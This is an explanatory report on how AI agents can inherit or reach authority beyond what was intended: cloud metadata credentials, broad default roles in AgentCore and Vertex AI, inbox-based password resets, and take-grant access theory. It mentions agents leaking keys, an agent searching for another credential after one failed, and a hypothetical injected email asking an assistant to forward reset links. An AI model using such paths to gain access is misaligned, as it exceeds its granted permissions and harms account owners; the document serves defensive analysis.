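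Most of the data came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019. According to Capital One, it included names, addresses, dates of birth and self-reported income. The intruder also obtained about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. In 2021, further analysis found the Social Security numbers of about 4,700 more people in the files. The first credential was enough to cause a breach of this size, and there is no sign of a second hop to another system, since the bank says the intruder obtained no login credentials.

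The firewall apparently hadn't been using the access that caused the harm. Capital One told the FBI that the role did not ordinarily list buckets. Between 1 January and 20 July 2019, the role opened one of the stolen files only once, when the intruder copied it. Neither Martini nor Capital One explains why a firewall's role could read credit card applications. If the role had lacked that permission, the same misconfiguration would have exposed far less.

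The firewall was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it carried out an outsider's command from a position where the endpoint would supply keys. Other organizations had the same weakness. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleges that the same person scanned for misconfigured firewalls and stole data from more than 30 organizations, including a state agency and a university.

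Capital One learned of the theft almost four months later, after a stranger emailed to say that some of its data appeared to be on GitHub. Its federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving major systems to the cloud and to correct the deficiencies promptly (OCC, 2020).

### What the second version stops

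Later in 2019, AWS introduced a second version of its metadata service. The announcement doesn't mention Capital One, but a misconfigured web application firewall is one of the four faults the new version is designed to withstand. The others are misconfigured reverse proxies (servers that pass on requests to a website), misconfigured network equipment, and server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets outsiders make a website send requests they choose. In all four cases, an outsider gets something inside the machine to forward a request.

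Under the new version, a program first sends a PUT request, which websites rarely use, and receives a secret session token. It must include that token in a header (a labelled line) in each later request. A session can last up to six hours, and the token works only on the machine that requested it. AWS found that the vast majority of misconfigured firewalls don't pass on PUT requests. The service also refuses to issue a token if the request has a header that reverse proxies normally add.

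The last protection limits how far the token can travel. Each network device that forwards the packet carrying the token subtracts one from a counter in the packet, and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. AWS calls the counter's starting value the hop limit. With a limit of 1, the token can reach programs on the machine but can't leave it.

| Protection | What it blocks | Effect on an agent with a shell on the machine |
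|---|---|---|
| PUT request, then a token in a header | Most requests forwarded by firewalls or faulty websites | None, because the agent can send both itself |
| Refusal of requests with the proxy's header | Requests forwarded by reverse proxies | None, because the agent's requests don't have the header |
| Hop limit of 1 | Tokens sent beyond the machine | None for programs run directly, but it can block some containers |
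| Switching the endpoint off | Every request | The agent can't get the role's keys there, but neither can programs that need them |

Whether the new version protects the role therefore depends on the agent's tools. If an agent's only tool fetches web pages and a hostile page tells it to visit the endpoint's address, the new version would probably block the request, because the tool resembles a careless proxy. An agent that can run its own code can make the same requests as the software the endpoint was built to serve.

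The hop limit can stop an agent in a container, but only as a side effect. Frichette, who writes about cloud security, says Docker containers on the default network can't reach the endpoint when the limit is 1, because their traffic passes through an extra network device. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* says this can cause problems for containers and that the limit can be set as high as 64. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, machines started from the standard Amazon Linux 2023 image accept only the new version but have a limit of 2 so that containers can work. The higher limit makes this default more permissive towards an agent in a container, even though requiring the new version makes it stricter towards outsiders.

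The older version also remains available unless the customer requires the new one, according to AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance*. Customers can count how often programs still use the older version before turning it off, and can write access rules that reject keys obtained through it. Neither measure affects an agent that obtained its keys through the new version.

### How readily an agent uses what its environment holds

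*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority leakage" for agents that inherit credentials, network access and other rights from the environment they run in. In one example, an agent running in a container with AWS credentials opens storage buckets while processing an untrusted repository.

Goel tested four such risks with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, running each scenario ten times with and without a defence. In the ambient-authority scenario, secrets stored in environment variables appeared in the agent's output, logs or network requests in all ten runs. After Goel removed the secrets from the environment, none leaked. The agent completed its task in every run with or without the defence, which added about 23 seconds.

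In another scenario, the task required only reading and writing files, but the agent used its shell in 40% of runs. Limiting the agent to the tools it needed eliminated shell use, but task success fell from 70% to 60%.

Goel designed these scenarios to bring out the risks and doesn't present the results as estimates of how common those risks are. The results show that the agent could do its work without the secrets, at least in this setting. But on a cloud machine, removing the secrets from the environment variables would not have stopped the same agent from requesting the role's keys through the metadata endpoint, so the role's permissions would also matter.

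### Default roles in agent services

AWS runs agents for customers through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which normally starts a separate small virtual machine for each user session. Each agent has an execution role. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* states that any code inside the virtual machine can get that role's credentials from the machine's metadata endpoint. The isolation protects other customers and other sessions, but it doesn't limit what the role can do in the customer's own account.

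Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the role that AgentCore's starter toolkit created automatically. The role gave access to resources throughout the account, not just the agent's own. An agent with this role could download every container image in the account, start other agents, use every code interpreter, and read or alter other agents' stored memories. Palo Alto Networks sells products for finding this kind of problem, as do the other security companies whose findings follow.

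To read another agent's memory, the agent needed the memory's identifier. Unit 42 found one in a file inside the other agent's container image, which the role could also download. The identifier was not a credential, because the role already had permission to read the memory. An inventory of keys and passwords would therefore not have included the identifier.

An agent can also gain authority indirectly, through access to a code interpreter, which is a separate sandbox where it runs programs. The interpreter can have its own role. If that role has permissions that the agent's role lacks, the agent can use them by submitting code, much as Bob gets a file's contents through Alice.

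Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the automatic roles have a "flat permission structure" and should "never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation. AWS's current guidance still describes the roles its command-line tool generates as broad and intended for development and testing.

The toolkit creates the agent's memory store and image repository, so it could limit the default role to those and let the customer add more access. There is an argument for a broader role, because the default has to work before the customer has decided exactly what the agent will do. But a warning about that breadth helps only customers who read it before they put their test agent into production.

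Unit 42's *Double Agents* found a similar problem in Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine. The researchers deployed an agent that obtained credentials from Google's metadata service. The credentials belonged to a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that its service can act in a customer's project. By default, the account could read every storage bucket in the project. It could also download container images from Google repositories that ordinary customer accounts could not open.

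The same credentials had OAuth scopes for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but access also required permission, and the account had none for any customer's mail or files. The agent therefore couldn't reach these services in the default setup. The researchers also learned the name of another restricted Google bucket but couldn't open it. Counting scopes or known names alone would have overstated what the agent could reach.

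Google revised its documentation and advised customers to replace the default account with one that has only the permissions the agent needs. It also told the researchers that the service agent could not alter the images Google uses in production. Unit 42 reports that Google changed the deployment process but doesn't say whether Google narrowed the account's default permissions. When another security company, XM Cyber, reported ways for a user with few permissions to take over privileged service agents in Vertex AI, Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

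OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, dates the Unit 42 disclosure to 31 March. Despite the title, the only exploitation Unit 42 describes is its own test, and the AWS findings also come from researchers' tests. The tests are good evidence of what the default roles allowed, but they don't show how many customers deployed agents with those roles or whether an intruder ever used one.

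### Code interpreters without a role

Some defaults are much narrower. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* found that AWS's built-in code interpreter includes the AWS command-line tool but no credentials for it. AWS says the built-in version has the most restrictive settings, while customers who create their own interpreter can choose its network access and role.

Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reported in 2025 that code in an interpreter with restricted network access could still get the credentials of the role a customer had attached to it. Because the word "sandbox" suggests that an interpreter is closed off, a customer may attach a powerful role to one without seeing the risk.

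Unit 42 also found that AgentCore's metadata service did not require session tokens, although AWS had offered them on its ordinary machines since 2019. Agents deployed since 14 February 2026 start with only the newer version of the service, which requires tokens. This helps if an outsider exploits a web flaw in the agent's software. Unit 42 points out that it makes little difference in a code interpreter, because the tool is meant to run arbitrary code.

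### One sandbox with three roles

Suppose a company's agent makes a chart from one month's sales file. The agent writes a short program, which runs in a code interpreter. The company's cloud account contains 40 storage buckets, 100 container images and a customer database that accepts connections from the interpreter. A settings file in one of the images contains the database password.

The model, the instructions and the task stay the same in every row below:

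| Role on the interpreter | Cloud access at the start | Further credential | Reachable closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad default | Reading every bucket and image | The database password | Reading all buckets and images, and reading and changing customer records |
| Minimal | Reading the sales file and saving to one folder | None | Reading that file and saving to that folder |
| None | None, because the agent's software supplies a copy of the file | None | No actions in the cloud account |

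The broad role is modeled on the bucket access that Unit 42 found at Google and the image access it found at AWS. In the earlier notation, the broad role gives $C^* = \{\text{role}, \text{database password}\}$, the minimal role gives $C^* = \{\text{role}\}$, and the interpreter without a role gives $C^* = \varnothing$. These results assume that the sales file contains no credentials and that the interpreter has no other way to reach outside its sandbox.

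Leaving a password in an image isn't far-fetched. With Dahlmanns and colleagues' share of images that hold a secret (8.5%), GitGuardian's share of image secrets that work (15%), and the same simplifying assumptions as before, the chance of at least one working secret among 100 images is about

$$1 - (1 - 0.085 \times 0.15)^{100} \approx 0.72$$

This is only a rough illustration, because it combines two different samples and most of the secrets that Dahlmanns and colleagues found were private keys. It still suggests that permission to read every image is more dangerous than it looks, because it often exposes credentials for systems that the role doesn't cover.

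The minimal role requires more work because somebody has to find out which files the agent needs and check what the access rules allow, which can be difficult when several rules apply at once. Running without a role avoids that work but requires software outside the sandbox to fetch the file, so it suits tasks whose inputs are known in advance. An agent that must search all 40 buckets for the right file needs either a broader role or a credential broker outside the sandbox that performs the search.

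BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* notes that AgentCore lets code interpreters and custom browsers run without a role, but requires one for the runtime, where the agent's main program operates. The third row therefore holds only if all the model's code runs in the interpreter. If the agent also has a shell in the runtime, it can get the runtime's role there. AWS recommends giving that role no more privileges than the people who can call the agent have. Otherwise, someone who can't open a file could ask the agent to open it.

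A minimal role also doesn't limit what an agent can do through programs outside its sandbox. In one of Goel's scenarios, such a program is an automated build and release process that runs with credentials for live systems.

AgentCore also lets customers run several agents on one machine in their own account. AWS warns that it does not isolate the agents' credentials there, so any code on the machine can read every agent's role credentials. If the chart-making agent shares a machine with an agent that manages the customer database, it can reach the database too, however narrow its own role is.

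## The email inbox: reaching other accounts through password resets

An agent that can read an email inbox may be able to get into accounts whose passwords appear nowhere in the mail, because most websites will email a new credential to the address on an account when someone clicks "Forgot password". Similarly, a cloud machine can supply a program with keys that nobody saved on its disk.

### How an emailed secret becomes proof of identity

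A reset link is a web address that contains a long random string. The website emails it to the address on the account and lets whoever opens it choose a new password. A one-time code is a short number that the person types into the website, usually within a few minutes. A sign-in link, or magic link, logs the person in without a password when they open it.

*Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022), a study of security failures in account creation, describes the emailed code or link as a "secret capability". It works like a bearer token, so anyone who has it can use it. *Web password recovery* (2018) explains that it identifies the right person only if nobody else can read that person's email. Connecting an agent to the inbox adds a second reader that the websites can't detect.

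Permission to read a mailbox can therefore give an agent authority over other accounts. Scanning the mailbox for stored keys wouldn't reveal this authority, because the reset link or code doesn't exist until someone requests it. The reachable closure $R(X)$ defined earlier has to include the credentials that a holder of $X$ can get a service to send, as well as those already in the mailbox.

To take over an account, someone must also request the reset, which usually takes only the account holder's email address, and someone must use the emailed link or code on the website. An agent with a mailbox and a web browser can do all of this. An agent with only a mailbox can't, but an outsider can do the rest if the agent forwards the link or code. An agent that did so at a stranger's request would be a confused deputy. *Agentic Email* quotes an imagined example by the programmer Simon Willison, in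 which a stranger's message asks an assistant to forward its owner's reset emails and then delete them.

### How many websites an inbox opens

In *Email as a Master Key* (2018), Li, Wang and Sun examined the 500 websites with the most traffic and found 239 where they could create an account and recover its password. Email alone was enough to reset the password on 213 of them (89.1%). They excluded 12 where an intruder couldn't learn the username from the mailbox and 7 that checked for suspicious logins. That left 194 websites, or 81.1% of the 239, where access to the inbox was enough to take over an account.

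To find the websites with login checks, the team logged in from one computer every day for a week. Three weeks later, they logged in again with a different browser and operating system, and with a connection that appeared to come from another country. Only 14 of the 239 websites blocked them or asked for more proof. Unlike most of the others, the six financial websites in the sample didn't let a person reset a password by email alone. Most online banks weren't in the sample, since only customers can open accounts there.

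*The 2FA Illusion*, by Wang, Arora and Reiter, gives newer figures that include passkeys. A passkey is a cryptographic key, kept on a device or synchronized between devices, that can replace a password. The team tested 50 major websites between August and October 2024, with and without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Of the 50, 49 allowed login with a single factor and 33 offered two-factor authentication.

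| What a person can use | Websites opened, two-factor off (of 49) | Websites opened, two-factor on (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 44 (90%) | 6 (18%) |
| Text messages | 31 (63%) | 9 (27%) |
| Authenticator app | 4 (8%) | 2 (6%) |
| Passkey | 15 (31%) | 10 (30%) |
| Everything on an unlocked phone, including email | 48 (98%) | 33 (100%) |

With two-factor authentication off, all 15 websites that accepted a passkey would also let in someone who had access only to the user's email account, because they had added passkeys without removing the older ways to log in. A passkey protects well against phishing, but on these websites it did not keep out someone else who could read the owner's inbox.

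Two-factor authentication made much more difference. It failed at six websites because they accepted an emailed code as the second factor and also reset passwords by email, so the inbox supplied both. In the notation that Wang and colleagues use, $X$ is account access, $P$ the password and $E$ the email account:

$$X \Leftarrow P \wedge E \quad\text{and}\quad P \Leftarrow E \quad\text{together give}\quad X \Leftarrow E$$

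Suppose a user has an account on all 50 websites and turns on two-factor authentication wherever possible. Someone with access to only that user's inbox can still get into 6 of the 33 websites that offer two-factor authentication. They can also get into at least 12 of the 17 that don't, because only 5 of the 49 websites in the middle column couldn't be entered with the inbox alone. That is between 18 and 23 websites in total, compared with at least 44 if the user leaves two-factor authentication off. Only one of the 33 websites required users to turn it on.

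These are all prominent websites, so the shares may differ for smaller ones. Wang and colleagues also left out checks for unusual logins, which would stop some of these attempts.

### Access graphs with AND and OR conditions

Some accounts open to the inbox alone, while others need the inbox and a phone. An account access graph represents both kinds. Its vertices are accounts, devices and credentials, and each vertex $v$ has one or more routes $S_1, \dots, S_k$. A route is a set of vertices that together are enough to open $v$:

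$$v \Leftarrow \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} \; \bigwedge_{u \in S_i} u$$

The large $\wedge$ means that a person needs everything in a route, and the large $\vee$ means that any one route is enough. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022) draw this with coloured arrows in *I’m Surprised So Much Is Connected*, giving each alternative route its own colour.

Forward chaining computes the reachable closure of such a graph, round by round as before. Starting from the set $A_0$ of things the agent already has, each round adds every vertex that has a complete route:

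$$A_{n+1} = A_n \cup \{\, v : S \subseteq A_n \text{ for some route } S \text{ of } v \,\}$$

### An example with eight accounts

Consider a hypothetical person who connects an agent to their main mailbox and lets it use a web browser. The agent can read the mail but can't change the mailbox's password. The routes to the person's eight accounts depend on whether they have turned on text-message codes as a second factor:

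| Account | Route with text codes off | Route with text codes on |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Inbox, through a sign-in link | The same |
| Shop | Inbox | The same, because the shop offers no second factor |
| Payment service | Inbox | The same, because it also accepts an emailed code |
| Old mailbox | Inbox | The same, because its owner has forgotten about it |
| Cloud storage | Inbox | Inbox and texts |
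| Website host | Cloud storage, where a file contains the password | Cloud storage and texts |
| Main mailbox, with full control | Old mailbox, which is its recovery address | Old mailbox and texts |
| Bank | Texts and the number on a bank card | The same |

Every route also needs the browser, so $A_0$ contains both it and the inbox. With text codes off, the first round adds the newspaper, shop, payment service, old mailbox and cloud storage. The second round adds the website host and full control of the main mailbox. The third adds nothing, so the agent can reach seven of the eight accounts.

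With text codes on, the first round adds only the newspaper, shop, payment service and old mailbox. The second round adds nothing, because the other four accounts need text codes. A simpler map, in which every arrow was enough by itself, would wrongly show the cloud storage, the website host and the main mailbox as reachable.

| What the agent has | Accounts reached, text codes off | Accounts reached, text codes on |
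|---|---|---|
| Inbox only | 0 | 0 |
| Inbox and browser | 7 | 4 |
| Inbox, browser and texts | 7 | 7 |

The last row could apply to an agent on a laptop that receives copies of its owner's text messages. The texts are then no longer a separate factor, so turning on text codes doesn't protect any account from this agent. The bank account remains out of reach because the card number is on the physical card, which is in a drawer.

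The agent began with permission only to read the main mailbox, but it can gain full control of that mailbox through the old one. It resets the old mailbox's password using a message sent to the main one, then resets the main one's password using a message sent to the old one. Hammann and colleagues asked 20 people about their accounts and found three such loops, in which two email accounts were recovery addresses for each other.

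The participants' graphs had between 30 and 59 vertices, although the interviews didn't aim to list every account. In 14 of the 20 graphs, the vertex that did the most to give access to others was a device rather than an email account. A phone or laptop often has the mailbox open already, and a phone also receives texts. An agent that controls such a device may therefore reach more accounts than an agent with a mail connector. The participants' average age was 25, and the team recruited them partly at universities, so older people's accounts may look different.

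An analyst drawing such a graph needs to know which accounts a person has. Much of this information is in the mailbox, in welcome messages, receipts and old password resets. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, an ETH Zurich thesis, proposes building the graph automatically from a person's email archive and exported data. An agent that reads the archive could learn the same things.

Forward chaining treats access as all or nothing. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024) instead gives each vertex a security score. If access requires several things, the vertex gets the score of the hardest one to obtain. If any one of them is enough, it gets the score of the easiest. An account with an excellent password and a weak recovery address therefore gets the recovery address's score.

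Like any closure, the result holds only until someone adds a phone number or changes a recovery address. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, extends the model to cover such changes, including those an adversary makes.

### How agent products connect to mail

The main assistants connect to Gmail through OAuth, with scopes that cover the whole mailbox. OpenAI's help page on Google apps, *在 ChatGPT 中使用 Google 應用程式*, lists the `gmail.modify` scope for ChatGPT, which allows it to read all mail and send messages. Since 28 August 2026, paying ChatGPT users can connect several Google accounts at once, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026). An agent connected to both a personal and a work inbox can reach the accounts tied to each.

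For Microsoft's Outlook, OpenAI lists permissions to read, change and send mail, including mail in shared mailboxes, and to change mailbox settings. A shared mailbox may receive password-reset emails for accounts a whole team uses.

Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes a similar range of actions for Claude, which can search, read, draft, send and forward Gmail messages. By default, Claude asks for approval before it sends or forwards anything. In Auto mode, it can do so without asking unless an automated check flags the action, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Approval before sending would give the owner a chance to stop the theft Willison imagined, but it wouldn't apply to an agent that reads a code and types it into a website through a separate browser tool.

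Google also runs an MCP server that lets other companies' agents use Gmail. In its setup guide, Google lists scopes for reading, composing and modifying mail, plus a settings scope for agents that create filters.

No Gmail scope excludes security messages. The closest is `gmail.metadata`, which Google describes as covering labels and headers but not message bodies. It would hide a reset link but not a code in the subject line, and an agent limited to this scope couldn't summarize mail.

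### Filters for resets and codes

Neither Anthropic's page nor OpenAI's current help page on Google apps mentions a filter that keeps reset messages or codes from the model. Either company may have protections it doesn't describe, but a user can't rely on them.

Other companies sell such filters. Material Security advertises one that finds password resets and sign-in links in a company's mail and redacts them until a person completes a login prompt. Because the product removes the secret from the mailbox, an agent can't get it through any mail tool. The email assistant Inbox Zero has a setting that can redact or block credentials before it sends text to an AI provider. The setting protects only mail that passes through Inbox Zero, and the company warns that it doesn't replace removing secrets from email.

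The idea predates these products. In 2018, Li and colleagues proposed that websites mark each recovery email with a special header. The mail provider would then withhold the email's contents until the reader proved their identity another way, for example with a text message. The team built a working version and roughly estimated that recovery messages make up 0.4% of all email, so people would seldom face the extra check and an agent could still handle nearly all of its owner's mail. But the scheme protects an account only if its website adds the header and the owner's mail provider takes part.

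A filter also causes problems when the owner wants the agent to log in somewhere. Nylas' *Extract an OTP or 2FA code from an agent inbox* shows developers how to have an agent watch its own inbox for a one-time code and extract it. This use is legitimate, and the separate inbox limits the risk because password resets for the owner's accounts would go to a different address.

The Nylas page is product documentation, and Willison's example is hypothetical. It is hard to find reliable reports of an agent using a reset message to enter an account nobody had given it. The PocketOS agent searched for another credential when the first one didn't work, so an agent that lacks a website's password might request a reset. How often agents do this is unknown.

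### What can still stop an agent

Checks for unusual logins are less useful against a person's own agent than against a stranger. These checks look for a new device, browser or country, and an agent that works in its owner's browser, on its owner's computer, logs in from the usual ones. An agent that runs in a distant data centre is more likely to trigger them.

Short expiry times don't help much either. OpenAI lets users set up tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives from a chosen sender or with a chosen subject, so an agent can respond while a code is still valid.

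Many websites email their users after a password reset or a login from a new device, but Wang and colleagues point out that someone who controls the mailbox can delete the warning. The `gmail.modify` scope is enough, since it lets an agent move messages to the trash. A website could instead send the alert to the owner's phone and wait a day before activating the new password. The owner would then have time to cancel the reset, provided the agent couldn't also read the phone's messages.

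Resetting a password also leaves a trace, because the owner's old password stops working. Logging in with a sign-in link or a one-time code doesn't change the password, so the owner may not notice that anyone else has logged in.

The surest protection is to give an agent that reads mail no access to the web. *Agentic Email* describes a person who gives an agent read-only access to email and no internet connection. The agent writes draft replies to a plain text file for a person to review. The agent can read a reset link but can't open it or send it to anyone, so in the eight-account example it reaches none of the other accounts. The drawback is that it also can't send a reply or book anything by itself.

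## The take-grant model: when reachable authority can be computed

The eight-account example had a fixed list of accounts and routes, so forward chaining had to stop. But an agent may be able to change the list by issuing a new token, sharing a folder or starting a second agent. In the 1970s, computer scientists studied rules for creating rights and passing them on. They found that no algorithm can compute what is reachable under every such set of rules, but that a very fast algorithm exists for some sets.

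### The safety problem

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a computer system as an access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a user or a running program, each column stands for an object, which can be a file or another subject, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the matrix by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. In one example, Sam creates a file called Data and becomes its owner. Sam then lets Joe read the file by using another command, which checks for ownership.

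The safety problem is to determine whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. For example, someone about to share a file would want to know whether the recipient could give strangers access to it. A company might ask whether an agent that can edit one project could ever gain the right to delete customer records.

### Why no algorithm works for every system

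Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. They did so by making the access matrix imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next move. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

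In the imitation, each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's state. Suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z and the machine is at the second cell in state $q$:

| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | W | own | | |
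| $s_2$ | | X, $q$ | own | |
| $s_3$ | | | Y | own |
| $s_4$ | | | | Z, end |

Suppose that when the machine reads X in state $q$, it writes Y, moves left and enters state $p$. The matching command checks that $s_1$ owns $s_2$ and that $s_2$ has the rights X and $q$. It then deletes those two rights and gives $s_2$ the right Y and $s_1$ the right $p$. If the machine moves past the subject marked "end", another command creates a new subject to extend the tape.

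At most one command can apply at any moment, so the changes to the matrix match the machine's steps exactly. The right that represents the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that solved the safety problem for every system could therefore also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

### Restricted cases and later corrections

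The tape can grow only because commands can create subjects. Harrison and colleagues showed that if no command creates anything, an algorithm can always answer the question, but it probably needs exponential time in the worst case. The limit on how many objects a real computer can hold doesn't make the question easy.

The question is also decidable if each command performs only one operation. If a right can leak in such a system, a fairly short sequence of commands will leak it, so an algorithm can search for one. But this restriction excludes most real systems, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

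Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the proof for these one-operation systems, which several textbooks had copied. The proof ignored commands that delete rights, on the grounds that deletion can't contribute to a leak. But under the 1976 definition, a right leaks whenever a command adds it to a cell that lacked it just beforehand. A subject regaining a deleted right therefore counts as a leak, which couldn't have happened without the deletion. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the result still holds.

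They also found that the 1976 paper's method for turning a question about one particular object into the general question doesn't work. It fails, for instance, if one command destroys the object and another recreates it. Tripunitara and Li proved separately that the safety problem is undecidable even for one named subject, object and right, as in the question about the agent and the customer records. The original undecidability proof needed only a small fix, for machines that start in their final state.

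### Four rules and a linear-time test

Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to the undecidability result. Instead of allowing any commands, it has four fixed rules. It represents a system as a graph, in which an arrow from $x$ to $y$ carries the rights that $x$ has to $y$. Two of these rights, take and grant, control how the others spread. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, states the rules, in which $x$ must always be a subject:

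| Rule | What $x$ needs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Take | The take right to $y$, which has a right to $z$ | $x$ gains that right to $z$ |
| Grant | The grant right to $y$, and a right to $z$ | $y$ gains that right to $z$ |
| Create | Nothing | A new subject or object appears, and $x$ has whatever rights to it $x$ chooses |
| Remove | Some rights to $y$ | $x$ gives up any of them |

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, studied graphs containing only subjects. In such a graph, $x$ can gain a right to $z$ if some subject already has that right and is connected to $x$ by a path of take or grant arrows, each pointing in either direction. A program can check this by searching the graph once, in time proportional to the number of vertices plus arrows.

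It may seem odd that the direction doesn't matter. Suppose an agent has the grant right to a helper program, which can read a database. The agent can give rights to the helper but can't take any from it. If the helper cooperates, they can get around this in four steps, which follow an example of Snyder's:

1. The agent creates a folder, to which it has both the take and grant rights.
2. The agent grants the helper the grant right to the folder.
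3. The helper grants the folder its right to read the database.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

Without the create rule, the agent could not have gained the right. But the algorithm doesn't have to try endless sequences of creations, because a new folder is connected only to its creator. The folder can help rights move between subjects that are already connected, but it can't connect two separate groups.

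Graphs that also include passive objects, such as files, need a more detailed condition, because a file can't take or grant anything. Snyder gives this condition too, and testing it also takes linear time.

### A chain of three credentials

The laptop example, in which a coding agent reached the customer database through three stray credentials, fits this model. With $t$ for take, $r$ for read and $w$ for write, the graph is:

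$$\text{agent} \xrightarrow{t} \text{environment file} \xrightarrow{t} \text{bucket} \xrightarrow{t} \text{settings} \xrightarrow{r,w} \text{database}$$

The first arrow comes from the developer's account, and each of the others represents a credential. The agent applies the take rule three times:

1. It takes the storage key from the environment file, which gives it an arrow to the bucket.
2. It takes the deployment token from the bucket, which gives it an arrow to the deployment service's settings.
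3. It takes the database password from the settings, which gives it an arrow to the database.

The laptop records the agent's access to the environment file as a right to read, but the file holds a working key, so the analyst has to draw that access as a take right. If it were labeled "read", the graph would leave out the whole chain of access that the key makes possible.

The agent is the only subject that acts in this chain. The chain meets Snyder's test for theft, in which someone gains a right although nobody who already had it grants it to anyone. Snyder also shows how to find the smallest number of subjects who must act for a right to spread. Bishop and Snyder suggest that this number might indicate how likely a transfer is, since larger groups of collaborators are harder to recruit. By that measure, chains of stray credentials are among the most likely transfers, because they need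 only one participant.

The take rule can't represent a hop that needs two credentials from different places, such as an encrypted archive and its key. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, handles these hops with rules that list everything a step requires, much like the routes in the email example. With $n$ capabilities and $m$ rules that each require at most $k$ of them, computing the closure takes time proportional to $n + mk$. Spera also proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden action alone may be able to reach it together, for example if one has the archive and the other has the key.

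In tests on 900 recorded sequences of tool use from public benchmarks, Spera found that 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results at once. Those were ordinary dependencies between tools, so the figure doesn't show how often credentials combine in this way. (Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method.)

### Passing on data without passing on rights

A program can reveal a file's contents without giving anyone a right to the file, as Alice does when she sends Bob copies of the password file. The take and grant rules don't cover this, so Bishop and Snyder added four more. In each of the following situations, $x$ can learn what $z$ contains:

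| Rule | Situation |
|---|---|
| Post | $z$ writes to $y$, and $x$ reads $y$, as with a shared mailbox |
| Pass | $y$ reads $z$ and writes to $x$ |
| Spy | $x$ reads $y$, while $y$ reads $z$ |
| Find | $z$ writes to $y$, and $y$ writes to $x$ |

Alice and Bob are an example of the pass rule, with Alice as $y$. The analyst adds a dashed arrow from Bob to the file to show that Bob may learn its contents but has no right to it. Information can't cross two files in a row, because someone has to carry the data at each step and files can't act. Bishop and Snyder proved that a linear-time test can still determine whether one party could ever learn another's contents through any mixture of passing on rights and data.

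Their proof treats rights and data as separate. A dashed arrow never lets anyone take a right, so every transfer of rights can come before any movement of data. Bearer tokens break this assumption. When METR's agent revealed its API key, the message moved data but also gave the attacker a working credential.

An analyst can handle this by treating "read" as "take" and "write" as "grant" wherever the data might include credentials. The original four rules then cover leaked keys too, and the test is just as fast. But it raises more false alarms, because most files that might contain a credential do not contain one.

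### A common misreading

By 2003, researchers had shown that at least three protection systems were decidable, meaning that it is possible to calculate which rights a program might gain. People often take the 1976 result to mean that nobody can ever do this, a reading that Miller and Shapiro correct in a footnote. They say it is possible, "indeed, depressingly easy", to design rules that make the question undecidable, but designers don't have to choose such rules.

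Harrison and colleagues had made much the same point by comparing the problem to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell, for every possible grammar, whether it is ambiguous, but a designer can prove that the grammar of a particular language isn't. They advised people who verify operating systems to study restricted or individual cases.

The misreading persisted anyway, and Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a "prevailing myth" that the safety problem is undecidable in any system where owners decide who may use their files. Other researchers had proposed a new kind of access control partly because they believed this. Li and Tripunitara gave an algorithm that decides safety for a well-known early owner-controlled scheme, in time that grows with the cube of the input size. Researchers are still studying the problem for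 newer designs, as in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025).

Even when the actual rules are undecidable, an analyst can replace them with looser rules that an existing algorithm can handle, for example by assuming that everyone who could approve a request will approve it. If the agent can't gain the right under the looser rules, it can't gain it under the actual ones. If it can, it may or may not be able to gain the right under the actual rules.

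A "no" from the algorithm is reliable only if the graph is complete. A forgotten token is a missing arrow, and the algorithm will miss any access that depends on it. For most companies, finding stray credentials and what they open is probably much harder than searching the finished graph.

### What agents change

The create rule covers agents that create keys or start other agents, as long as each new key or agent has only the rights its creator could give it. Some cloud roles also let their holder issue a key for another account. The analyst should draw such a role as a take right to that account. Tools that analyse cloud policies can help find these roles.

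*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines coding agents that start other agents. In OpenAI's Codex, certain new agents inherit the main agent's permissions, so each can do everything the main agent can. The number of agents may grow without limit, but *AuthorityLens* proves that a finite description is still exact under each configuration, because agents with the same authority can be grouped into one class.

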